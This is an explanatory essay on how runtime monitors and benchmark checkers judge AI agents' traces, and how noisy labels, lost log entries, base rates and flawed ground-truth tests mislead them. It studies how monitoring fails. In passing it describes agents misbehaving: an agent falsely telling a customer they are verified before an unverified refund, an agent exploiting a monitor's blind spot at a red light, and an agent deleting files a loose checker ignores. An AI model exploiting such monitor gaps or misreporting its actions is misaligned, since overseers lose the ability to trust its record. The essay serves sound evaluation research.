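Suppose a shop's account holds 1,000 dollars. At step 2, the agent issues a 20-dollar voucher. A colleague then pays an unrelated refund of 30 dollars, and a customer cashes the voucher. At step 5, the agent pays a refund of 60 dollars, which leaves 890. The loss attributed to the agent depends on the baseline, the situation with which the evaluator compares the actual one:

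| Baseline | Balance under the baseline | Loss attributed to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 1,000 | 110 |
| No action at all | 970 | 80 |
| No action at step 5, earlier actions kept | 950 | 60 |

The starting state is the easiest baseline to get from a log, but using it attributes the colleague's refund to the agent. The "no action at all" baseline gives the total effect of the agent's run, while "no action at this step" gives the effect of one action, which an evaluator needs to attribute a loss to a step. Researchers studying side effects in reinforcement learning use both, calling them the "inaction" and "stepwise inaction" baselines.

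The measured effects of the separate steps don't always add up to the total. If the evaluator compares the balances immediately after each action, step 2 shows no effect, because nobody has cashed the voucher yet, and step 5 shows an effect of 60 dollars. The other 20 dollars isn't attributed to any step. To find it, the evaluator has to continue both versions of step 2 until the voucher has been cashed.

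Comparing only the final states of two complete runs can also hide mistakes made along the way. If the agent wrongly freezes a customer's account at step 2 and unfreezes it at step 4, the final state is the same as if it had done neither, even though the customer couldn't use the account in between. Step-by-step labels would show the temporary freeze.

Inaction is also the wrong baseline for an omission. An agent that never sends a required document matches that baseline, so its measured effect is zero. The evaluator has to compare it with an agent that sends the document.

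Other people's reactions are the hardest part to account for. The table assumes that the colleague would have paid the 30 dollars anyway. But if the colleague paid because the agent had forwarded a request, the balance would have stayed at 1,000 without the agent, so the agent caused the full loss of 110. A log that records only the two events in order fits both explanations. In a simulation, the evaluator can rerun the colleague along with the agent. With a real colleague, the evaluator has to ask them or make an assumption, and should state any assumption next to the result.

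## How far does a wrong label move the verdict?

TRAC's soundness theorem assumes perfect labels, but few labellers outside a simulator are perfect. A labeller that is 98% accurate doesn't produce verdicts that are 98% accurate, because one wrong label may change nothing or may determine the verdict for the rest of the trace. The effect depends on the formula, the step where the error occurs, and whether the monitor resets.

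### One wrong label in the refund trace

Suppose the labeller wrongly marks *verified* as true at step 2 of the violating run, in which the agent issues a refund at step 4 without an identity check. The rule R, "no refund until the identity is verified" in its weak form, then becomes permanently True, and the correct labels at steps 3 and 4 have no effect. The agent could make fifty more unverified refunds and basic TRAC would still return "satisfied".

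The "always" version of the rule survives this error, because it uses *verified* only at steps that contain a refund. Other errors affect the two versions differently:

| Wrong label | R, basic TRAC | R, TRAC with Reset | "Always" version, basic TRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating run: false *verified* at step 2 | Violation missed | Violation reported at step 4 | Violation reported at step 4 |
| Violating run: false *verified* at step 4 | Violation missed | Violation missed | Violation missed |
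| Compliant run: *verified* left out at step 4 | No effect | False alarm at step 4 | False alarm at step 4 |
| Compliant run: false *refund* at step 1 | False alarm, permanent | False alarm at step 1 only | False alarm, permanent |

Alamdari and colleagues introduced resets partly because labels can be noisy, and the first and last rows show the benefit. In the third row, resetting is a disadvantage because the monitor needs the *verified* label to be correct again at the refund itself, whereas basic TRAC needs one correct *verified* label before the refund.

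A reviewer who reads the witness has some chance of catching the first error. It contains a single record, in which the customer sends an order number and the label is {*verified*}, and anyone reading it would ask where the identity check was. But this witness supports a "satisfied" verdict, and reviewers usually read the witnesses for violations.

Reinforcement learning has the same problem when an agent tracks its progress with predicted labels. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, describe a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. One cell contains iron pyrite, but the robot's model gives it a 60% chance of being gold. If the robot treats any label with a probability above 50% as true, a single dig there moves its reward machine to "has gold", and the robot heads for the depot without any gold.

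### The same labeller, two opposite failures

To see how errors add up over a trace, take the rule "never p", where p might be "the agent reveals another customer's address". Suppose that at each step without p, the labeller wrongly reports it with probability 2%, independently of the other steps. A clean trace of 50 steps avoids a false alarm only if the labeller is right 50 times in a row, so the probability of a false alarm is

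1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If each step independently has a 2% chance of a false report, the chance of at least one false report is 18% over 10 steps and 98% over 200. To keep that chance down to 5% over 50 steps, the labeller could make a false report at only about one step in a thousand.

Now suppose that 5% of traces really contain p, once each, and that the labeller misses a true p 2% of the time. Out of 1,000 traces, 950 are clean, and the monitor flags about 604 of them. It also flags nearly all of the 50 violating traces, because a labeller that misses the real p can still report a false one at any of the other 49 steps. Only about 50 of the 654 flagged traces contain a violation, so a flag raises the probability of a violation only from 5% to about 8%. The absence of a flag is much more informative, because it lowers that probability to about 0.1%.

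Some of the correct verdicts are also based on the wrong evidence. If the real violation is equally likely to occur at any step, the monitor's first flag is a false alarm in about 18 of the 50 correctly flagged traces. An evaluator who uses the first flag to find the action that caused the violation would pick the wrong one in those traces.

For "eventually p", where p might be "the agent sends the customer a receipt", the same errors have the opposite effect, because one false report of p is enough to satisfy the rule. If the agent never sends a receipt in 50 steps, the probability that a false report hides this is 64%. If the agent does send one, the monitor misses it only when the labeller misses the real receipt and makes no false report at the other 49 steps. The probability of this is 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹, or 0.7%. The table compares the two rules, again assuming that 5% of traces are violating.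 For "eventually p", compliant traces contain p once, and the evaluator counts a rule that is still open at the end of the log as violated.

| Per 1,000 traces | "Never p" | "Eventually p" |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant traces reported as violations (of 950) | 604 | 7 |
| Violating traces reported as violations (of 50) | 50 | 18 |
| Reported violations that are real | 8% | 72% |
| Measured violation rate (true rate 5%) | 65% | 2.5% |

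So there is no general answer to whether a labeller is accurate enough. Here the evaluator would greatly overestimate violations of one rule and underestimate violations of the other by half. An evaluator who knows the labeller's error rates can correct the measured violation rates, but can't tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

The refund rule combines both kinds of exposure. If *refund* is always labelled correctly, R misses an unverified refund at step t whenever the labeller has falsely reported *verified* at any step up to t. This has probability 1 − 0.98ᵗ, or 8% at step 4 and 64% at step 50. For the "always" version, the probability is 2% at any step. However, R is less prone to false alarms on a compliant run. If the check comes at step 3 and the payment at step 4, R gives a false alarm only if the labeller misses *verified* at both steps (0.04%), while the "always" version gives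 one whenever the labeller misses it at step 4 (2%). The "always" version is therefore better for an evaluator who worries more about missed violations, even though the two formulas are equivalent under perfect labels.

A deadline limits how often a wrong label changes the verdict. Under the cooking game's knife rule, a false report of cutting can hide a violation only if it falls within the four steps that the rule allows. If the false-report rate is 2% per step, this happens about 8% of the time, however long the game lasts.

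Parac and colleagues saw this kind of accumulation when they made the sensors for coffee, the office and the decorations all noisy in the coffee-delivery task. At every step there was some chance that the hand-written reward machine would register both coffee and office by mistake, and over a long episode that chance built up until it could end the episode early. Although the hand-written machine described the task correctly, a reward machine learned from the noisy data did better because it let this probability build up more slowly.

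### When violations are rare

A long trace isn't necessary for false alarms to outnumber real violations. The general formula, which *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses to score monitors of agents, is

precision = π·Se / (π·Se + (1 − π)·(1 − Sp))

π is the base rate, the share of traces that really contain a violation. Se, the sensitivity, is the share of violating traces that the monitor flags, and Sp, the specificity, is the share of clean traces that it does not flag. For "never p" above, π = 0.05, Se = 0.993 and Sp = 0.364, which gives 0.076.

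The failure rate in a test set is often very different from the rate in actual use. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested detectors of failed runs on a set in which 144 of 165 runs had failed, and found precision of 0.97 to 0.99. One of the detectors caught 63% of failed runs and wrongly flagged 10% of successful ones. At those rates, its precision would fall to 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and to 0.06 if 1% did.

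The clean traces matter too, because some are easier to mistake for violations than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. Despite that score, its precision was only 0.076 when 2% of runs were under attack, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. Precision rose to 0.117 when the runs without an attack were all ordinary, and fell to 0.039 when they were all hard cases. Likewise, a shop where many customers almost complete the identity check should expect more false *verified* labels than one where customers either pass it or never start.

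Base rates also apply to single labels. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a coffee sensor is 99% sensitive and 99% specific, and two of the 108 cells in the office contain a coffee machine. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell and the sensor fires, the probability that there really is coffee is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

For the office, which occupies one cell, the same calculation gives 0.48, so a report from a 99% accurate sensor would be wrong slightly more often than right. Accuracy is also a poor guide here because a broken sensor that never detected coffee would still be right in 106 of the 108 cells, an accuracy of 98%.

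### From a confusion matrix to a probability

The calculations so far treat one simple rule at a time. Research on self-driving cars offers a more general method. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) use a classifier's confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each output for each true class, to compute the probability that the whole system satisfies an LTL rule.

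In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells. Beside cell 57, the pavement contains a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing, and this doesn't change during the drive. The car must stop at cell 56 if there is a pedestrian. It must not stop there otherwise, and it must not stop earlier. At every step the classifier looks at the pavement again, and the car's controller treats the answer as true. One of their confusion matrices is:

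| Classifier's output | True: pedestrian | True: object | True: empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method has four steps:

1. Fix what is really on the pavement, for example a pedestrian.
2. For each position and speed of the car, and each of the three possible outputs, look up what the controller would do next.
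3. Add the probability of that output, from the pedestrian column, to the transition between the car's current state and its next one. The result is a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state.
4. Use a standard program for such chains to compute the probability that a run satisfies the formula.

Mistaking the pedestrian for an object early in the drive is harmless because the controller slows down for both, but mistaking the pedestrian for an empty pavement makes the car speed up. A car that starts at the top speed of 10 can change its speed by only one unit per step, so to stop it needs the label "pedestrian" or "object" nine times in a row and then "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.089. (The paper prints 0.895, which seems to be a misplaced decimal point.) Cars that start more slowly do better because they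 have more time to recover from a mistake.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between precision and recall for the pedestrian class. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop for an object or for nothing, so no setting was best for all the rules.

An evaluator could apply the same construction to a monitor, with the remaining formula in place of the car's position and speed. This goes beyond what Badithela and colleagues tested, but the refund example is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that at each step the labeller falsely reports *verified* with probability 2%, falsely reports *refund* with probability 1%, and misses a real refund with probability 1%. For rule R on the violating run, basic TRAC's verdict has these probabilities:

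| After step | Open | Satisfied | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 91.3% | 5.8% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 91.5% |

The final "violated" figure includes the 2.9% of cases in which the monitor reported a violation before any money moved. In those cases, the verdict is correct for the run as a whole but places the violation at the wrong step.

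### When errors repeat

All these calculations multiply the probabilities for separate steps, which is valid only if the errors are independent. A classifier that labels the same pedestrian ten times will probably make the same mistake more than once. In the extreme case, it gives the same answer at every step. The fast car then stops whenever that answer is "pedestrian", so its probability of stopping is 10/15, or 67%, instead of 9%, even though the confusion matrix is the same.

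False alarms for "never p" also fall when errors repeat within the same trace. Suppose the labeller misreads every step of 2% of clean traces and reads the rest correctly. Its error rate per step is still 2%, but it gives 19 false alarms in 950 clean traces instead of 604.

Correlated errors can, however, make the monitor more likely to miss every violation. Suppose an agent makes five unverified refunds and the labeller has a 2% chance of missing each one. If the errors are independent, the "always" version of the rule misses all five about three times in a billion. If something common to all five refunds causes the errors, it misses all five 2% of the time, the same as for a single refund.

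In the refund trace, the labelling error seems likely to repeat. A language model that labels each step from the whole conversation will still have the agent's false "you are verified" in its input at step 4. If the sentence misleads the model once, it will probably do so again. The "always" version then fails too, although an error at step 3 alone would not have made it fail.

Labels can still mislead when they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Li and colleagues describe a case where the mining robot believes a cell has a 30% chance of containing gold. If the robot treats each dig there as independent, its estimated probability of having found gold after k digs is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 83% after five. But the digs are all in the same cell, so either all of them yield gold or none do, and the probability should stay at 30%. They saw the same error in a simulated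 kitchen, where the agent stayed in the entrance hall and became more and more confident that the chores in the next room were done. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), an agent that knew which labels were linked in this way coped much better with labelling errors than one that assumed independence.

### How accurate are language models as labellers?

Alamdari and colleagues measured how often six language models labelled individual propositions correctly in their three environments:

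| Labelling model | IPC-Trucks (truck deliveries) | TextWorld (cooking game) | ScienceWorld (laboratory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

They describe the models as highly effective labellers. That's fair for the cooking game and the laboratory, except for the smallest model, but generous for the trucks, where about one label in five was wrong. The figures also combine false reports with misses, which do very different damage. If there are ten propositions and only one is true at each step, a labeller that always returned the empty label would score 0.90, but a monitor using it would never detect a forbidden action.

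In the cooking game, the smallest model was clearly worse than the others. In the truck puzzle, all six models scored within 0.02 of one another, which suggests that the cause isn't a lack of ability. The following explanations are inferences, because the paper doesn't report the accuracy for each proposition or the models' typical mistakes.

The models may have lacked information. The labelling prompt asks whether the current action uses a certain item or performs a certain action. If the models were given only that action, even a perfect reader would have had to guess whether a loading area was free. Alternatively, the models and the simulator's code may have evaluated a proposition differently, for instance one before the action and the other after it. All the models would then have lost the same points.

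It's also surprising that TRAC came first in the truck puzzle with labels this poor. Delivering all 20 packages takes more than 50 actions. If 22% of the labels for a forbidden event had been false reports, spread independently over the steps, nearly every clean trace would have produced a false alarm for every "never" rule. TRAC could hardly have beaten the judges with that many false alarms, so most of the errors must have fallen where they had little effect on the verdict.

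The rules make this plausible. Twenty-two of the 27 concern which area a package goes into, the order of deliveries, or how often the agent loads a package, and a labeller can get most of what it needs for these from the wording of the actions. The other five depend on less visible facts, such as whether an area is free or where the truck is. Even for these, many errors would have no effect. For example, a wrong label for "a1 is free" is harmless while the truck is driving, though it matters when the agent loads or unloads something.

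The scoring probably also helped TRAC, since it followed TRAC's own counting conventions. TRAC's first place shows only that it did better than the judges, and this environment was hard for them too.

Alamdari and colleagues could test these explanations with their existing data by counting false reports and misses separately for each proposition, and by counting how many wrong labels changed a verdict. If the errors are concentrated in the propositions about hidden state, giving the labeller the earlier actions should help more than switching to a larger model.

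## What can a monitor still conclude from doubtful labels?

The monitors in the previous section treated every label as correct. A monitor can instead allow for wrong or missing labels, and give a verdict only if the evidence still supports one. How much it can conclude depends on what may have gone wrong with the labels and what else the evaluator knows.

### Four kinds of damage

Researchers in noisy runtime verification study how to monitor a system over an unreliable connection. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, mention messages from the Mars Science Laboratory that arrive out of order and unmanned aircraft that lose some of their telemetry. They define four kinds of damage to a sequence of labels, each of which can happen more than once:

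- Loss deletes a label, for example because the logging service drops a step.
- Reordering swaps two neighbouring labels. In an agent's log, this could happen when one tool call returns its result later than the next one.
- Corruption replaces a label with a different one. The wrong labels in the previous section were all of this kind.
- Repetition, which they call "stutter", duplicates a label, as when the software logs the same call twice.

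A rule is immune to a kind of damage if the damage never changes whether the rule holds. Monitoring is trustworthy if a verdict from the damaged labels is also correct for the original ones. Ferguson and colleagues note that researchers have defined both ideas in several ways that don't seem to be equivalent. A monitor can be trustworthy for only one of its verdicts. For the rule "never reveal another customer's address", missing labels can hide a violation but can't cause a false report of one, so the evaluator can rely on a reported violation but not on the absence of one.

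The table shows how each kind of damage can affect four rules, assuming that *verified* stays true after the identity check and that the agent takes one action per step.

| Rule | Loss | Reordering | Repetition | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always, if *refund* then *verified* | Hides violations | No effect | No effect | Hides violations, causes false alarms |
| R: no refund until the identity is verified | Hides violations | Hides violations | No effect | Hides violations, causes false alarms |
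| At most one refund | Hides violations | No effect | Causes false alarms | Hides violations, causes false alarms |
| Examine each item in the step after taking it | Hides violations, causes false alarms | Hides violations, causes false alarms | Causes false alarms | Hides violations, causes false alarms |

The two versions of the refund rule respond differently to reordered labels. In the violating run, {*refund*} at step 4 comes just before {*verified*} at step 5. If these labels arrive in the opposite order, the check appears to come before the payment and R is satisfied. The "always" version tests each label separately, so it still detects a label that has *refund* without *verified*, in any order.

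Repetition is the least harmful because, by a standard result about LTL, it can't affect any rule written without the "next" operator. The last two rules in the table need that operator, either to tell two refunds from one or to refer to the following step.

Earlier work classified LTL rules by whether a monitor for them can withstand a given kind of damage. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) write in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* that this work covered only yes-or-no verdicts and used no assumptions about the system.

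Full immunity to loss or corruption makes a rule useless to a monitor. Suppose a rule is immune to loss and a monitor reports a violation after ten labels. Deleting those labels one at a time can't change whether the rule holds, so whatever follows them must violate the rule on its own. Any sequence could have followed them, so no trace can satisfy the rule. The argument for corruption is similar, because changing one label at a time can turn any ten labels into any other ten. Apart from rules that are always true or always false, the only rules immune to loss or corruption are therefore those that a monitor can't settle from any finite log, such as "the agent keeps sending status reports forever".

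If the steps are numbered, the evaluator can put swapped labels back in order, remove duplicates, and see where a label is missing. But a corrupted label can still have the right number, so numbering may not reveal it.

### When only a few labels are wrong

A monitor can conclude more if the evaluator can limit the number of errors. Ferguson and colleagues prove two results for a trace with at most *l* corrupted labels, where *k* is any whole number from 1 upwards:

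- If a proposition appears in at least *k* + *l* of the received labels, it was really true at *k* or more steps.
- If it appears in fewer than *k* of the received labels, it was really true at fewer than *k* + *l* steps.

They also prove that these thresholds are the best possible. Any other LTL condition on the received labels that guarantees the same conclusion applies to the same traces or fewer.

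If a rule allows at most one refund and at most one label can be wrong, three *refund* labels prove a violation, and the absence of *refund* labels proves compliance. With one or two, the monitor can't decide. A compliant run with a single refund therefore stays undecided even if every label is correct. For the rule "never p", the labels can't prove compliance if even one may be wrong, because that label may be the one that should have contained p.

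Raising the threshold also makes the monitor miss more violations. In the previous section, a labeller with a 2% chance of a false report at each step gave a false alarm in 64% of clean 50-step traces. About 98% of those traces contain at most three false reports, so requiring four reports would reduce false alarms to about 2%. But if the agent really did p once, the monitor would miss it about 93% of the time. Such a threshold works only for violations that an agent repeats many times.

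A second source of labels can help more than a higher threshold. Suppose a payment system's log may have one pair of neighbouring entries swapped, and a language model labelling the same steps may get one label wrong. Both give the sequence "identity check, payment, confirmation". Ferguson and colleagues prove that if the events are mutually exclusive, the evaluator can trust every entry on which the two sources agree except the last. Here, the evaluator can conclude that the check came first and the payment second. The confirmation remains uncertain because it may have come one step later. The log could have swapped it with the entry before it, and the model could have mislabelled the third step as the confirmation.

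### Verdicts that allow for gaps

A monitor normally treats a proposition as false if it is missing from the label. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, object that this confuses "false" with "unknown". In their example, a rover inspects barrels in a nuclear facility and must not abandon its mission unless there is gamma radiation. In one trace, the rover returns to base at a step whose label doesn't mention gamma radiation, so an ordinary monitor reports a violation. The label would look the same if the radiation sensor had failed, and in that case the rover might have been right to leave.

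They solve this by replacing each proposition with two, one reporting that it is true and the other that it is false. If the label contains neither, the value is unknown. A violation of the rover's rule then requires an explicit report that there was no gamma radiation.

An evaluator can use Bollig's definition to reach a verdict from doubtful labels. The verdict is "violated" if every run of the system that fits the observations breaks the rule, and "satisfied" if every such run complies. Otherwise, it stays open.

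Suppose the labeller can't determine whether the customer is verified at steps 3 and 4 of the refund trace, but it detects the payment at step 4. The monitor then keeps a set of remaining formulas instead of just one. After step 3, the set contains R and True. After step 4, it contains False for the case where the customer was not verified and True for the case where they were, so the verdict is open.

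Now suppose the labeller reliably reports at step 5 that the customer is not verified. The evaluator can infer something about step 4 from this only by also assuming that verification never expires. With that assumption, the customer can't have been verified at step 4 either, so only False remains and the verdict is "violated". If sessions can time out, the assumption is wrong and the evaluator could blame an agent that checked the identity properly.

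A monitor that knows how the system behaves can also infer events that no label records. In one of Bollig's examples, an observer can't see an error directly, but the system always shows a particular signal at some point after an error and never shows it otherwise. An observer who sees the signal therefore knows that an error occurred. However, the signal can take arbitrarily long to appear, so the log of an agent's task may end first.

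A monitor must also keep track of which unknown value is which. In an example by Kallwies and colleagues, the sum of a processor's last three load readings must not exceed 15. The first reading is missing but must lie between 1 and 5, and the next three are 4, 5 and 7. The monitor keeps a running total by adding each new reading and subtracting the one that drops out. If it stores only ranges, the total after three readings is between 10 and 14. Adding 7 and subtracting a number between 1 and 5 gives a range from 12 to 20, so the monitor can't tell whether the limit was exceeded. If it stores the missing reading as x instead, the total is x + 9 + 7 − x = 16, which proves a violation. Ranges alone don't record that the number added and the number subtracted are the same.

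Kallwies and colleagues prove that their monitor gives only correct verdicts and gives each one as soon as the information allows. They tested it on car emissions and heart monitoring. In the heart data, monitors that used ranges never recovered from even a short gap, while theirs did. However, the stored formulas can grow with each new unknown. The monitor can keep them to a fixed size if the rule uses only yes-or-no facts or only linear arithmetic, but not always if it combines the two. A refund policy with approvals and spending limits combines them, though memory is unlikely to matter in a log of a few dozen steps.

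### Adding probabilities

"Open" is a safe verdict, but it doesn't distinguish a 1% chance of a violation from a 99% chance. If the labeller gives probabilities, the monitor can calculate how likely each verdict is. Researchers have studied such calculations for reward machines, where an agent needs to know how far it has got in a task but can't be sure which events have occurred.

In the simplest calculation, the monitor keeps a probability for each state of the machine and updates them all after every step. To find a state's new probability, it takes every pair of previous state and label that leads to that state, multiplies the pair's two probabilities, and adds up the products. This is correct only if the labels at different steps are independent.

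The steps may not be independent. Suppose the labeller gives *verified* a probability of 20% at each of the first four steps and detects a refund at step 4. No identity check runs during these steps, so the customer was either verified throughout, perhaps from an earlier session, or not verified at all. The probability of a violation is therefore 80%. But a monitor that treats the steps as independent calculates the probability that the customer was never verified as 0.8⁴, or 41%, and rates the run as probably compliant. The "always" version of the rule again avoids this error.

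The agent in the previous section's kitchen example makes a larger error of this kind. In the version in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, the chance that the dishes need no washing is one in three, but after ten steps outside the kitchen the agent estimates it at 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or 98%.

A monitor can also become overconfident if it treats repeated readings of the same evidence as independent. Suppose a mining robot's camera reports "gold" for 80% of squares with gold and 20% of squares without it. A report of gold then favours gold by 4 to 1, so if the odds were even beforehand, the probability of gold rises to 80%. Five independent reports of gold would favour it by 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if a piece of pyrite that fools the camera once will fool it every time, the last four reports add nothing and the probability is still 80%.

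If an evaluator asks the same language model five times whether a transcript shows a verified customer, the answers may differ, but they all depend on the same transcript and the same model's weaknesses. After the first answer, the evaluator would probably learn more by checking the database once than by asking the model four more times.

### Ways to track progress in the mine

*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* compares several ways of handling uncertain labels in the mining task. Four squares of a small grid contain gold. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the depot with gold, and the episode ends at the depot whether or not it has any. Each move reduces the total reward by 0.05, so trying every square reduces it substantially. The robot never sees whether a dig has produced gold and has only an estimated probability for each square.

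| Method | How it tracks progress | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Rounds each label to true or false and follows the reward machine | Keeps no record of its uncertainty |
| Independent Belief Updating | Keeps a probability for each state of the machine and treats labels as independent | Counts repeated evidence as new |
| Belief Updating+ | Does the same, but knows that a square gives the same result at every dig | Somebody has to supply the links between labels |
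| Recurrent Policy | Uses a neural network with memory that learns from the whole history, without labels | Hard to train |
| Reward Machine State Modelling | Trains a network with memory to predict the machine's state from the history | Needs the correct states for training |

In the mine, the paper compared the first three methods with an agent that knew the machine's true state, as the labelling error gradually increased. The error was either in all squares or a false belief that one particular square contained gold. With perfect labels, every method was close to optimal. Thresholding withstood small errors but failed as soon as a square crossed the 50% line. Independent Belief Updating usually dug in the same square repeatedly. Belief Updating+ was much more robust, but it is difficult to use when there are too many states to list.

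The paper tested Thresholding, Independent Belief Updating, Recurrent Policy and Reward Machine State Modelling in two small worlds that the agent saw as images. One was the kitchen. In the other, the agent had to drive through a junction without passing a red light, but could see only forwards. If the light is usually green, Thresholding counts an agent that reverses through the junction as not having passed a red light, so the agent has an incentive to do this without looking. As expected, Thresholding failed completely at the junction, and Independent Belief Updating failed in the kitchen. Recurrent Policy also did poorly. Reward Machine State Modelling learned about as well as an agent that knew the reward machine's true state.

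This suggests predicting a monitor's state directly, instead of labelling each proposition and then correcting for links between them. The evidence comes from two simple environments, with eight training runs per method. The networks also learned and acted in the same environment, so the results don't show whether a predictor trained in a simulator would work on a real shop's logs. Although the finished agent acts without perfect labels, the network that predicts the monitor's state has to learn from examples that give the correct state, so somebody must have had a trusted labelling function during training.

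### Learning the machine itself

In these experiments, the agent received a correct reward machine and only the labels were uncertain. Prob-IRM, the method of Parac and colleagues, also learns the machine from noisy labels:

1. It converts each sensor reading into a probability, using the sensor's error rates and how common the event is.
2. It turns each noisy trace into several possible yes-or-no traces by random draws. An event with a probability of 65% appears at that step in about 65% of the draws.
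3. It removes empty labels and merges identical neighbours.
4. A logic-programming system called ILASP searches for a simple machine that explains most of these traces. Each unexplained trace adds a penalty, which is higher if the draws produced that trace often.
5. The agent uses the machine and keeps a probability for each of its states. When an episode ends, Prob-IRM compares these probabilities with what really happened. If the average error is too high, it learns a new machine.

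The error in the last step is −ln(q), where q is the probability the agent assigned to the actual outcome. If the agent assigned 99.99% to "task unfinished" and the task was unfinished, the error is almost zero. If it assigned 0.01% to success and succeeded, the error is about 9.2.

Ignoring rare traces protects the learner from noise, but some rare traces show valid behaviour. Parac and colleagues therefore add examples generated from the current machine, so that the learner retains paths the agent seldom takes. Removing empty labels can also hide delays. If an agent takes an item, does something irrelevant for a step and then examines the item, the shortened trace makes it look as if the agent examined the item immediately. Prob-IRM couldn't reliably learn the cooking game's rule about the next step from such traces.

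*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method, which was limited to grid worlds. The October 2026 version uses neural networks and also handles continuous states. Across several noise levels, its agents performed about as well as agents with hand-written machines, even though the method has to discover the structure of the task. They also performed better than agents that relied on a neural network's memory alone. However, the method's belief update treats the steps as independent, so a sensor that makes the same mistake on every visit to a place could mislead it, as happened with the mining robot.

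Prob-IRM also assumes that one signal is always correct: the record, at the end of each episode, of whether the agent succeeded, failed or hadn't finished. Parac and colleagues consider this reasonable if, for example, a human supervisor can judge the outcome accurately. An evaluator with unreliable step labels but a dependable check of the final result would be in a similar position. If the final check were wrong, however, ILASP would search for a machine that explained the wrong outcomes, and agreement with them would count as success in the error measure.

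## Where have ground-truth checkers in agent tests been wrong?

Prob-IRM could learn from noisy step labels because it treated the outcome of each episode as certain. Agent benchmarks treat their checkers' verdicts the same way, and so does anyone who reads the leaderboard. The checker therefore serves as a state oracle. It usually labels only the final state, often with the single proposition "the task succeeded". Since 2025, several groups have reviewed these labels by hand and found many of them wrong.

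### Too strict, too loose or blind

A task statement requires certain facts to be true at the end, and a checker tests certain facts. The checker is too strict if it tests something the task doesn't require, because it can reject correct work. It is too loose if it leaves out something the task requires, because it can accept a failure. It is blind to harm by the agent that neither the task statement nor the checker mentions.

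SWE-bench Verified contains an over-strict test. The benchmark has 500 problems from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and an agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass. In one problem, the agent must make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The original fix added a helper function named "get_annotation", and the tests import it by that name, but the problem description never mentions it. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, many valid solutions therefore fail with an import error.

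Another problem in the same family of benchmarks has a test that accepts an incorrect patch. The plotting library seaborn mishandled missing values when fitting a curve to x and y. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) shows a patch that removes the missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. If x is missing in one row and y in another, the lengths match but the patch pairs the wrong values. The patch passed because the test only uses data in which x and y are missing in the same rows.

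Zhu and colleagues note that the checkers in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, verify only the state relevant to the task. If an agent was asked to rename a file and also deleted the folder beside it, the checker could still report success.

A checker with a wrong reference answer rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones. For one question in *WebArena*, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, the reference answer was "24 orders" when the correct answer was 21. *Surfer 2* (2025) corrected 71 such reference answers before reporting its own agent's score.

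### Two audits of coding tests

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers on each, and keeping 500. By early 2026, progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI then audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team re-checked every fault they flagged.

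The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests enforced a particular implementation, as in the type-hint example. In 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description didn't ask for. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. It can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and over-strict tests are one reason for failing. The 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500, but OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside its sample. The audit is also a poor guide to loose tests, since the sample would have excluded any problem that o3 always passed because the test was too weak.

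If nobody could solve those 82 problems from the description alone, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled which software version had introduced that parameter. So an over-strict test lowers scores and also gives an advantage to models trained on the original fix.

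OpenAI organised both rounds of review itself and doesn't report an outside check. A developer also benefits if errors in the benchmark explain its models' failures. However, OpenAI published the two examples in enough detail for others to verify them.

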